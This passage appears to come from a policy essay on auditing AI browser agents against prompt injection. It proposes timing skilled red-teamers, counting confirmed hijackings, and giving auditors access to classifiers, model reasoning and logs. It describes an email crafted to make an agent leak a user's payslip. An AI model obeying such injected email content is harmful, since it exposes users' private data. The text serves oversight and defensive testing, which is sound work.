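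It would also be worth reporting how long skilled attackers take to break the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues measure the time each tester spends getting past them, and require testers to be at least as able, well funded and motivated as the real attackers they represent. For a browser agent, the firm could report how many hours it took to write an email that tricks the finished product into leaking a payslip. That would finally provide a measure of progress toward OpenAI's aim of making attacks more costly.

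A safety case needs a count of what happens to real users, which no test can replace. A firm could report every quarter how many tasks its agent performed, how many hijackings the firm confirmed, how it discovered them and how long it took to block each one. The count would miss hijackings that nobody noticed, so a firm with better monitoring would look worse than one that didn't monitor. Auditors could correct for this by secretly sending test attacks to accounts they control and seeing how many the firm detects. Firms may not be ready to report this way, since the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites research that even leading ones often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

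Auditors would need much more access than customers get, and OpenAI has shown that a firm can give it. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI, the institute received unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off individual protections on request. The testers met its staff about once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

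The same arrangement would work well for prompt injection. An auditor who could turn off Claude's action classifier, or read the agent's reasoning about a hostile email, could find out whether the safeguards fail together. The auditor could also check the enforced limits if it had access to the code, and the incident count if it had access to the logs.

Lee and colleagues propose that a government body or accredited third party examine each safety case, and that oversight organisations share a registry of the approved versions. Those organisations could then see when a firm dropped a limit, as OpenAI may have done with its limit on downloads when it replaced Atlas.

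For now, outside testing depends on the firm's consent. OpenAI invited both government institutes and wrote the public account of what they found, and Perplexity chose and paid Trail of Bits. An auditor would be more useful to Maya if the contract guaranteed, before testing began, that the results would be published whatever they were.
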